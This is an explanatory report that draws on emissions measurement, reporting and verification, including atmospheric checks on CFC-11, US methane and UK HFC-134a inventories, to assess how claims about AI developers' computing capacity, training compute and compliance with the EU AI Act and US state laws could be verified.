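# What emissions measurement and verification suggests for verifying AI development claims

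## How emissions and AI computing are reported

Countries in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, use common methods to report their own greenhouse-gas emissions to the United Nations. Teams of international experts then review the reports. For some gases and some places, scientists also compare the reported figures with measurements of the air. The whole process is usually called measurement, reporting and verification.

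Artificial intelligence has no such settled procedure. Outsiders who want to know how much computing an AI company owns, or how much it used for a particular model, depend on what the company tells them and what they can infer from chip sales, satellite pictures and power connections. Some governments have begun to ask for reports. For about thirty years, climate reporting has involved a similar task, in which a party reports a quantity about itself and others, who can observe that quantity only in part, have to decide how far to believe the figure.

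### The emissions inventory

The methods come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. In a primer on its guidelines, IPCC (2008) defines an inventory as estimates of all human-caused emissions and removals (such as carbon dioxide absorbed by a growing forest) of specified gases, from all sectors, in a given area over a given time. Countries can estimate most of their emissions but not measure them, according to the Consultative Group of Experts' *Training Materials for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, slides for officials who compile inventories; for example, metering all road transport would be impractical.

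So the compiler multiplies:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data are the amount of some activity, and the emission factor is the emissions per unit of it. Suppose a country's power stations burn 10 million tonnes of hard coal in a year, and each tonne releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2). The line in the inventory is then

10 million tonnes of coal × 2.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of coal = 24 million tonnes of CO2

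Compilers estimate the CO2 from burning coal by multiplying the tonnage burned, which comes from energy statistics, by an emission factor. The factor depends on the carbon in the coal, which a laboratory can measure. Nearly all the carbon that enters the furnace leaves as CO2, so this calculation gives a good estimate even without an instrument in the chimney. A country without its own laboratory figures can use the IPCC's default factor, which is a Tier 1 method. Tier 2 uses national factors, and Tier 3 uses detailed models or measurements. Some sources need different calculations. Landfill waste gives off gas for years, so compilers model its decay. For forests, they can compare the carbon in the trees at two dates.

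Compilers build the total from small sub-categories, such as cars within transport, up to four sectors: energy; industrial processes and product use; agriculture, forestry and other land use; and waste. They convert all gases to CO2-equivalent, a unit that weights each gas by its warming effect over a set period, so that they can be added together. The total covers one calendar year and the national territory, with written rules for awkward cases. Countries report fuel for international flights and shipping separately from the national total. If a driver buys petrol in one country and burns it in the next, the emissions count in the country where it was sold. Such a rule can assign emissions to the wrong place physically, but it stops two countries from both counting the same tonne or both leaving it out.

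A ministry, environment agency or statistics office usually does the compiling. The government that promised to cut emissions therefore also keeps the accounts.

### Report, review, revise

Each party to the Paris Agreement files a biennial transparency report, which contains its greenhouse gas inventory and describes progress toward its own climate target. The second round is due by 31 December 2026, according to *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*, a page kept by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). The least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion. Industrialized countries must also submit an inventory every year, and by 20 May 2026 the page listed inventories from 38 parties, counting the European Union as one. China, India and Brazil had not yet filed. The United States, whose withdrawal from the agreement took effect in January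 2026, is not in the page's table.

*Transparency Outlook*, a secretariat presentation by Icmeli, describes the next steps. In a technical expert review, reviewers check whether the information is consistent with the rules, consider progress toward the target, and identify improvements and needs for training or staff. Other governments then ask questions online and in a session where the country presents its report, a step called "facilitative, multilateral consideration". The reviewers cannot impose penalties, but the country is supposed to make the improvements in its next report. When it corrects a method, it also recalculates earlier years, because a trend that mixes two methods is unreliable.

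The reporting cycle is slow, and not all parties report on time. The UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* (2025) counted 88 parties that met the first deadline, at the end of 2024, and 22 more that reported in the following nine months. *Transparency Outlook* (Jigme, 2026), another set of secretariat slides, puts the number of first reports at 129 by February 2026, 87 of them from developing countries. Expert teams had conducted 50 reviews in 2025 and planned 32 more for the first quarter of 2026. The emissions figures are also old by the time anyone reviews them, because a report due in December 2024 only had to cover emissions up to 2022. AI developers replace their leading models several times in such a period. Governments must review the reporting rules by 2028.

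### Chips, operations and data centers

An AI chip is a processor built to do many multiplications and additions at once, because these operations make up most of a modern AI model's computation. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), such as the H100, and Google's TPUs. Ordinary processors can do the same calculations, but far too slowly to be a practical substitute.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. An H100 can reach about 10^15 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) at the 16-bit precision common in training, though large training runs get perhaps 40% of that. People in the field use "compute" for both capacity, which is a speed measured in FLOP/s, and the amount of computation used, which is a count measured in FLOP.

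Training builds a model by repeatedly running data through it, scoring the output, and slightly adjusting the model's billions of internal numbers. The total number of operations this takes is the training compute. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, treats training compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do. At 40% of peak speed, a single H100 chip would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 of them would need about a month.

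Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. One answer uses a tiny fraction of the computing that a training run does, but a popular service produces so many answers that inference can occupy a large part of a developer's chips. The operator can use software to switch the same chips between training and inference.

A data center is the building that houses the chips, along with their networking, cooling and power supply. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 10,000 chips in the example need up to 7 megawatts, excluding cooling. The largest AI sites now draw hundreds of megawatts or more. According to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Energy and resource efficiency*, by the German network regulator (Bundesnetzagentur), data centers of all kinds accounted for up to 1.5% of the world's electricity demand in 2024, and their demand will double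 by 2030.

Large models have needed many scarce, power-hungry chips, which is why people who want to verify AI development are interested in compute. The other main inputs, data and algorithms, fit on a disk. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that verifiable controls are easier to place on chips because they are physical objects. The paper also plans for two developments that would weaken this case: developers may learn to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and better algorithms may get more capability from the same compute. Unlike CO2, which directly causes warming, computation is harmless in itself, and a figure such as 10^25 FLOP is a proxy for abilities that may or may not come with it.

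### What AI developers report now

Of the current regimes described here, only the European Union's requires developers to give the authorities a compute figure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that under the AI Act, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this second threshold, or of learning that it will, and must include information showing that the threshold has been or will be crossed. A notification can therefore come before training has finished, whereas an emissions inventory always covers past emissions. The provider may argue that its model is harmless despite its size. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission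 can also designate a model that no provider has reported, and it must publish a list of systemic-risk models.

The fuller account is not public. Annex XI of the Act, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to document the training compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. They give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, on request. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that a provider that does not know its energy consumption may estimate it from the compute. Neither figure can then be used to check the other.

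These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, a source of evidence with no close equivalent in the Paris cycle.

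In the United States the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes that an Illinois law will follow in 2027. As enacted, SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest of these developers must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. By that date, large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must register through a portal the state opened on 10 November 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the reports are exempt from the public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post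 *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. On 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Both states use compute to determine which developers the law covers, but the reports they require are about safety.

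At the federal level, everything is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors on whether AI systems behave as their designers intended (The Straits Times, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls*, 2026). Under deadlines set on 3 December, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The White House has asked them to "monitor model safety" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external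 auditor*), but nobody has asked them to count chips.

A separate executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). President Biden's 2023 order went further by requiring companies to share safety test results, but Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). The 2023 order also required anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, which is the closest US rules have come to a capacity inventory.

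Beyond these duties, developers choose what to publish. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the hardware and training compute, while Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3.1 gave both.

### Four kinds of claim

The things AI developers and states say about their computing fall into four kinds.

1. **Capacity owned.** In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of that year.
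2. **Compute used for a model.** Meta put the training of its largest Llama 3.1 model at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.
3. **How compute was divided between purposes.** In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI. *Fortune* later reported, from unnamed sources, that the team never got it.
4. **That something was not done.** In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time.

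Computing capacity is calculated like an emissions inventory. The compiler multiplies the number of chips of each type by that type's speed and adds up the results across sites. But capacity is a stock, closer to a list of a country's power stations than to their emissions in a year. The counterpart of a national emissions total would be the number of operations a developer's chips performed in a year, which none of the regimes above requires. Estimating that number from capacity takes a figure for how heavily the chips were used, which is much less certain than the carbon content of coal.

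The compute used for a model is a flow, like a single line of an emissions inventory or the emissions of one factory. It is also calculated by multiplication, from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. A reviewer with access to the developer's records could recalculate it, as reviewers do for the coal line of an inventory.

Dividing AI computing by purpose only partly resembles dividing an emissions inventory by sector. A government can defend its sector split with sales statistics, because coal for power stations and petrol for cars are different goods with different buyers. But the same chip may train a model one day and answer questions another.

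Emissions compilers make claims of the fourth kind, that something did not happen, when they enter "NO" ("not occurring") for an activity that does not exist in a country. For an activity like coal mining, a map is usually enough to check the claim. A secret training run would not show up on a map. Checking that none took place requires a complete list of chips and an account of what each one was doing, and the claim is unreliable if even one building is missing from the list. A developer that does not notify the European Commission is also implicitly claiming that it has trained nothing above 10^25 FLOP that it needed to declare. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computation if they adopted the rules immediately, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

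## What outside measurements have found in emissions reports

A reviewer who works only from a country's own files can check its arithmetic and choice of method, but will not find a factory that the files leave out. For some gases, scientists can estimate emissions independently by measuring the gas in the air. The IPCC considers it good practice to compare such estimates with reported emissions, according to *Evidence of a recent decline in UK emissions*, a paper on refrigerant gases. Through these comparisons, scientists have found banned production that no government had reported, a large undercount in the US methane inventory, and an overcount in a British inventory.

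### From a concentration to an estimate of emissions

A monitoring station measures a concentration, such as 83 parts per trillion (ppt) of a refrigerant. To convert that into emissions in tonnes per year, scientists need to know how much of the gas the air would have contained without those emissions, and where the air travelled before it reached the station.

Mace Head is a station on the Atlantic coast of Ireland. The UK government's *Verification of UK greenhouse gas emissions using atmospheric observations* (2020) explains that much of the time the station receives clean westerly air from across the ocean. Measurements of that air give the background concentration. Easterly winds bring pollution from the land to the east, and emissions there cause the rise above the background.

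A weather model then traces the air backwards. Say, Manning and colleagues (2016), in *Re-Evaluation of the UK's HFC-134a Emissions Inventory Based on Atmospheric Observations*, used the British Met Office's model to reconstruct, for every two hours of measurements, where the air had been over the previous 30 days. From this they could work out how much a tonne released in any given place would raise the reading at the station:

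measured concentration = background + sum over all places of (emissions there × their effect at the station) + error

Suppose there is only one source region. The station measures 86 ppt against a background of 83 ppt, and under that day's wind each 1,000 tonnes a year from the region would add 1.5 ppt. The extra 3 ppt then implies that the region is emitting about 2,000 tonnes a year. In practice, researchers estimate emissions from many map squares at once (about 25 km across in the British case), using years of readings taken under different winds. Working backwards from concentrations to sources in this way is called atmospheric inversion.

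Many different emission maps can fit the same readings. Most inversions therefore also use a prior, which is an estimate made beforehand and often the official inventory itself. The computer looks for a map that fits the readings without straying too far from the prior. Worden, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Top-down benchmark of US methane inventories reveals regional discrepancies in activity-based estimates*, give the result in one line, leaving out the error terms:

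estimate = prior + A × (true emissions − prior)

For a single source, A is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much the observations contribute to the estimate. If the inventory has 10 units and the truth is 16, an A of 0.5 gives an estimate of 13. If cloud or a lack of stations reduces A to 0, the estimate is 10, the inventory's own figure. Anyone who compares only the two totals will mistake this for agreement. Worden and colleagues warn of this problem in the Bakken oilfield in North Dakota, where their satellite data had little sensitivity to emissions.

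Errors can also come from the instruments, the modelled winds and the background. Researchers usually estimate these errors by repeating the calculation with different assumptions. Say and colleagues varied the background and the time window, and gave the prior so little weight that it hardly affected the result.

### CFC-11: production that nobody reported

CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone, and countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol to end its production by 2010. Reported production was close to zero from 2006 onwards. Governments were in effect claiming that something was not being done, which is the hardest kind of claim to check for AI training. Scientists still expected old foam to leak some CFC-11, but they expected the leakage to shrink.

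Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found otherwise in data from remote stations around the world. CFC-11 concentrations fell by 2.1 ppt a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 ppt a year in 2015–2017. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys CFC-11 over decades, so a slower fall means that either more of the gas is entering the air or less of it is breaking down. A simple three-box model of the atmosphere gave emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year.

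The team then looked for explanations other than new production. Changes in high-altitude winds can slow the decline without any new emissions, and more detailed models suggested that they might account for as much as half of the apparent rise in emissions. They could not account for all of it, because the concentration gap between the northern hemisphere, where most emissions occur, and the southern had widened by 50%, and no simulation with constant emissions reproduced that. Old foam was also an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak at twice the rate of 15 years earlier. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn readings of CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia, which they had not done before 2013. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

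Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which country was responsible. In 2019, scientists using stations in South Korea and Japan attributed at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern mainland China. They could not locate the source of the rest or tell which industry was responsible. The evidence about industry came from investigations on the ground by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the *New York Times*, which had reported that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas. Chinese inspectors closed some illegal plants, but the production they found was small compared with the emissions scientists had inferred.

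By 2019 global emissions had dropped to about 52,000 tonnes, 18,000 less than the year before and close to the 2008–2012 level. Emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes a year from their 2014–2017 average. The monitoring network had revealed the breach and then shown that most of it had stopped, without relying on inspectors' findings. But the first paper appeared only in May 2018, about five years after emissions began to rise.

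### Methane from US oil and gas

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates methane from oil and gas mostly by counting equipment and multiplying by emission factors. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) instead scaled up measurements of whole facilities, many of them taken downwind, to a national total. Its estimate for 2015 was 13 million tonnes, compared with the EPA's 8.1 million, and the two uncertainty ranges did not overlap.

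Scaling up from a sample can introduce errors, so the researchers tested their method against estimates made mainly from aircraft over nine production areas, which together supplied about 30% of US gas. The two totals for these areas differed by 11%, well within the uncertainty.

Most of the gap with the EPA's inventory came from production sites, where Alvarez and colleagues estimated 7.6 million tonnes and the inventory had 3.5 million. They thought malfunctions were the most likely reason. When they rebuilt the production part of the inventory with newer emission factors for each type of equipment, the total came within about 10% of the EPA's, so outdated factors could not explain the difference. An aerial infrared survey of some 8,000 sites had found large plumes at about 4% of them, and 90% of these sightings were of hatches and vents on storage tanks. The survey found no large plumes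 from pneumatic controllers or equipment leaks, the two biggest sources in the inventory. The EPA's factors mostly described equipment in working order, so its estimate could have been far too low even if it had counted every well.

The newest comparison found a gap of about the same size. Estrada, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying national, state, and oil/gas field methane emissions and trends*, used 7.6 to 10.4 million satellite observations a year from 2019 to 2024 and ran 42 inversions with different settings to gauge the uncertainty. They estimated that oil and gas emissions were 64% above the EPA inventory and all human-caused methane emissions were 34% above it. They used the EPA inventory as their prior, which if anything would have pulled their estimates toward the official figures.

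The satellite data also show no change in methane emissions over the period, whereas a new US inventory, designed to be comparable with the EPA's, shows them falling by 1.8% a year. Some of the reported fall occurred because the compilers had switched models for landfills. For oil and gas, both methods show a decline, but it is 1.1% a year in the inversion and 3.5% in the inventory. An error in the trend matters more than a constant error in the level for a country that has promised a percentage cut.

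Other outside estimates also exceed official figures, though by different amounts. Oil & Gas Watch's *Data from satellite tracking methane releases* (2026) reports that MethaneSAT satellite data showed emissions about 50% above official estimates on average across 45 oil and gas regions worldwide. EnergyCapital reported on a study that found US emissions were three times the government's figure, with more than half coming from at most 1% of sites. The studies cover different places and years, so some variation is expected, but it leaves outsiders less sure of the size of the EPA's error than of its direction.

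### HFC-134a in the United Kingdom

HFC-134a is a coolant, used mostly in car air conditioners, and a strong greenhouse gas. The UK reported emissions of 5,920 tonnes for 2012, about twice the 2,800 tonnes that Say and colleagues calculated from the Mace Head readings. Overreporting made the government's record look worse, so the most likely explanation was a mistake.

They looked for it in the inventory model, which multiplies the number of cars by the share with air conditioning, the amount of coolant in each unit and a leak rate. The model also assumed that every unit was topped up every year. A unit leaks a percentage of the coolant it holds, so one that is kept full loses more than one that is slowly running down. Carmakers typically recommended a service every two years. Assuming that half the cars were serviced each year would reduce the 2010 figure of 6,000 tonnes by about 1,000.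 The servicing rate that best fitted the air data was even lower, at around 14% of cars a year.

Yet the researchers declined to recommend a new number. A lower refill rate, fewer cars with air conditioning and smaller emissions from aerosol cans could all bring the total down, and the researchers could not tell from the air data which correction was right. Car air conditioning did not explain the whole gap, since the compilers would have had to delete it from the inventory altogether to match the air-based total. The aerosol figure probably needed to fall by about 80%, to roughly the level that Germany reported. Even without air samples, a careful reader could have become suspicious of the UK's reported loss per vehicle, which was 107 grams a year, 27 grams more than in the nearest comparable European country.

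In response, the government commissioned a new inventory for the gas, and the two methods then agreed more closely, according to the University of Bristol's *Examination of HFC emissions in the UK leads to Government rethink*. But for all HFCs together, the air-based estimate for 2008–2018 still averaged 73% of the inventory's.

Britain now routinely compares its national emissions inventory with estimates based on atmospheric measurements. Ricardo's *UK NID 2025* (2025), the document that accompanies the inventory, presents the comparison in an annex, with separate entries for gases such as HFC-134a. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency publishes a similar comparison in *Annex 6 Ireland NID 2026* (2026), and treats a large difference as a sign of where to investigate, without presuming that the inventory is wrong. *Monitoring the impact of EU F-gas regulation* found that successive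 versions of Italy's HFC-134a inventory had moved closer to the atmospheric estimate.

British and American scientists had similar evidence, but the British achieved much more with it. The UK government was already paying for the measurements at Mace Head, and the scientists reviewed the assumptions with the department responsible for the inventory. Studies documented the US methane gap over a decade ago, and it still exists. In 2025 the United States suspended its reports to the UN altogether.

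### Where the air cannot settle the question

Air measurements help least with carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, the largest part of most countries' inventories. Plants and soils take in and give off more than ten times as much CO2 each year as people release by burning fuel. A good growing season can change a country's CO2 balance by more than a sizeable error in its coal figures would. Laboratories can identify fossil carbon in air samples because it has lost its radioactive carbon-14, but the analysis is expensive and there are few samples. Checks on fossil CO2 therefore rely on fuel and trade statistics, which also contain errors.

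The method can fail to show where emissions rose, even for a synthetic gas with no natural source. Global emissions of HCFC-141b, another foam-making chemical, rose by about 3,000 tonnes a year between 2017 and 2020. The best estimate for eastern China was a rise of 1,000 tonnes, but the range ran from a fall of 2,900 to a rise of 3,800. The region could therefore account for all of the global increase or none of it, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. The estimate relied on Gosan, a station in South Korea that detects almost no emissions from western China.

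Closer stations would help. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* uses data from two sites in Zhejiang province that are more sensitive to eastern Chinese sources than Gosan is. But those sites are inside China, and a government that wanted to hide emissions could refuse to allow them.

### Four conditions for a useful outside signal

Where these checks worked, four things were true of the signal. An outside signal about AI computing would need to meet the same conditions.

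An outside measurement is a better check on a report when it measures the reported quantity itself. The Mace Head station detects HFC-134a, the same substance that the inventory counts, so nobody has to argue about how to convert one quantity into another. CFC-11 met this condition less well, because the Montreal Protocol limits production and the stations detect emissions. Much of the illegal gas may still be in new foam, so estimates of unreported production for 2013–2018 run from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, a far wider range than for emissions.

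*The party reporting emissions cannot withhold the evidence.* Because air crosses borders, scientists could measure Britain's emissions from Ireland and China's from South Korea. If measurers need permission from the party they are examining, the sample may be biased. Alvarez and colleagues point out that companies with clean sites are probably more willing to let a measurement team in, and that workers take more care when they expect one. The researchers therefore relied mainly on downwind readings, taken with little or no warning to the operator. Satellites need no permission, so Estrada and colleagues could produce figures for 2024 after the US government had stopped sending reports.

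*The background is known.* CFC-11 has no natural source, and scientists knew roughly how fast old foam leaks it, so they could tell that an extra 13,000 tonnes a year was entering the global atmosphere. Fossil CO2 does not meet this condition. US methane falls in between, because 10 million of the 47 million tonnes a year that Estrada and colleagues found came from natural sources such as wetlands.

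*Someone can locate the source.* Treaty duties fall on particular countries, and an unexplained global excess doesn't identify which country is responsible. How well an inversion can locate emissions depends on the size of the territory and the strength of its sources. In the US satellite study, A was 0.72 for California but 0.07 for Rhode Island, whose emissions were too weak for the satellite to separate from its neighbors'. Scientists traced the CFC-11 emissions to a region of China, but it took investigators on the ground to find the foam makers.

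A signal that only partly meets these conditions can still be useful if the error is big enough. Methane has a noisy background and many small sources, but measurements still showed that an inventory was millions of tonnes too low, although they would have missed an undercount of 5%.

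## Choosing a unit of account for AI computing

A company that owns 10,000 chips of one Nvidia model and 5,000 of one Google model cannot report a meaningful total until someone decides how many of the Nvidia chips equal one Google chip. Emissions compilers have the same problem with methane and carbon dioxide. They solved it with a table of conversion factors, which depends on a debatable choice and which the IPCC has revised several times.

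### How CO2-equivalent works

The conversion factor for a gas is its global warming potential (GWP), which is the warming a tonne of the gas causes over a chosen period divided by the warming a tonne of CO2 causes over the same period. CO2 therefore has a GWP of 1. The period is conventionally 100 years, as the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* explains.

The choice of period matters for methane, which traps much more heat than CO2 but breaks down in about 12 years on average. The IPCC's *Table 7.SM.7* (2021) lists its GWP as about 81 over 20 years, 28 over 100 years and 8 over 500, so a leak of 1,000 tonnes of methane can count as about 81,000, 28,000 or 8,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. No measurement can show which figure is right, because that depends on how much people care about warming in the next two decades compared with later.

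The 100-year convention understates the effect of a new methane source by a factor of four to five over the source's first 20 years, according to an IPCC finding quoted by the farming news site Agriland. The convention overstates the effect of a steady source, such as a herd that stays the same size.

The IPCC put methane's 100-year weight at 21 in 1995, 23 in 2001, 25 in 2007, 28 in 2013 and 27.9 in 2021. The 2021 report also offers a choice of weights. According to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, the 27.9 counts only the warming from methane itself, not from the CO2 it turns into. For a country that emitted a steady million tonnes of methane a year, switching from the 1995 weight to the 2013 one would have raised its annual figure from 21 to 28 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

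This causes little trouble because all parties to the Paris Agreement use the 100-year values from the 2013 report until they jointly adopt newer ones. When the weights change, the parties recalculate earlier years as usual. Inventories also list each gas in tonnes, so a reader who prefers the 20-year weights can redo the sum.

### Five candidate units

Proposed rules for AI use different units. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them name thresholds, and all four would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the four would also cap a computing cluster's speed in FLOP/s, and another would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s.

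| Unit | What it counts | Good for | Bad for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Chips of a named model | Comparison with sales records and counts on site | Adding unlike chips |
| H100-equivalents | Peak 8-bit speed, in multiples of one H100 | Totals for a mixed stock of chips | Chips whose main strength is memory |
| FLOP/s | Peak operations per second at a stated precision | Limits on the size of a cluster | Showing what the owner did with it |
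| FLOP | Operations performed in one job, such as a training run | Claims about a particular model | Comparing capability across years |
| Megawatts | Electrical power of the computers | Checks from outside the site | Comparing chip generations |

The nearest thing to CO2-equivalent is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centers, uses it to add up different chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

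H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is the H100's peak speed at 8-bit precision. Nvidia's data sheet gives twice that figure, but only for "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. Epoch AI halves the data sheet's figure because most workloads are not sparse. It chose 8-bit precision because it believes most leading training runs now use that precision. An H100 is half as fast at 16-bit precision. A FLOP/s limit that specified neither the precision nor whether sparsity counts would allow a fourfold disagreement about a single chip's speed.

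Counting chips needs rules too. Nvidia's GB200 combines two B200 GPUs, and its NVL72 server contains 72 GPUs, or 36 GB200s. Epoch AI finds that when industry sources mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 GPUs, although a literal reader could count 100,000 GPUs.

A regulator has to assume a running time to compare a limit in FLOP/s with one in FLOP. Both proposals that cap cluster speed also ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. One sets its speed cap at 10^19 FLOP/s, and a cluster at that cap would have to run at full speed for more than three years to reach the FLOP limit. The other allows 10^20 FLOP/s, at which a cluster would reach the limit in about four months.

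Megawatts are the easiest of these units to estimate from outside, but the amount of computing per megawatt changes with every generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power, estimated from the cooling equipment and other evidence. That is about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. For 2028 it projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW, or about 2,290 per megawatt, 2.7 times as many.

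The difference between individual buildings is larger still. Each of the five has about 79 MW of IT power, but the first, which opened in 2024, holds about 40,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects the fifth to hold about 400,000. The last two buildings are projections, and their plots were still empty in May 2026. If the projection is roughly right, a rule that limited each building to 79 MW would allow ten times as much computing by 2028 as in 2024. A reviewer could still use power as a check if each chip model had its own value for compute per megawatt, as each fuel has its own emission factor.

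The H100-equivalent has its own weakness, because it compares chips by arithmetic speed and can undervalue those with fast memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after US export rules limited the arithmetic speed of the chips it could sell there. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers obtained 1,495,352 H20s, equal to 223,658 H100-equivalents, or about 0.15 each. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's stored numbers from memory, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The converted figure gives a fair idea of how large a model those chips could train, but it probably understates the number of users they could serve by a factor of several.

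A second weight for inference would help, just as a 20-year global warming potential helps people worried about near-term warming. Whatever the weights, developers should report the number of each chip model alongside the converted total, as emissions inventories report tonnes of each gas. Anyone could then recalculate the total when a better formula appears.

### The same FLOP buys more each year

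All five units are only proxies for what AI systems can do, and their relationship to capability changes over time. While a tonne of methane released today has the same effect as one released in 2023, the same number of training FLOPs now produces a more capable model, because developers have better algorithms and data.

Researchers usually measure this "algorithmic progress" by how fast the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls. A standard estimate is about threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarizes. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

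Several newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of one generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But this result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress at all, to 50.

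MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated more directly how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on how governments could halt AI development.) For each level of capability, the paper fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average.

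Anson Ho, first author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and objected that such lines often rest on a handful of models. Some of the apparent saving may also come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one and counts only the small model's compute. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold, though Ho says this estimate could easily change.

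Other recent estimates are still near threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that better algorithms cut the cost of inference about threefold each year. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson studied 809 models and found that progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year.

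Yet estimates from the same data vary widely depending on exactly what is measured. By the end of the period, the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a fixed, fairly low score needed 50 times less compute. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold. Efficiency also varied 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, so a regulator who knew the industry's average rate exactly could still be badly wrong about a particular model. Compute is a better guide among the most capable models, where it accounted for 80–90% of performance.

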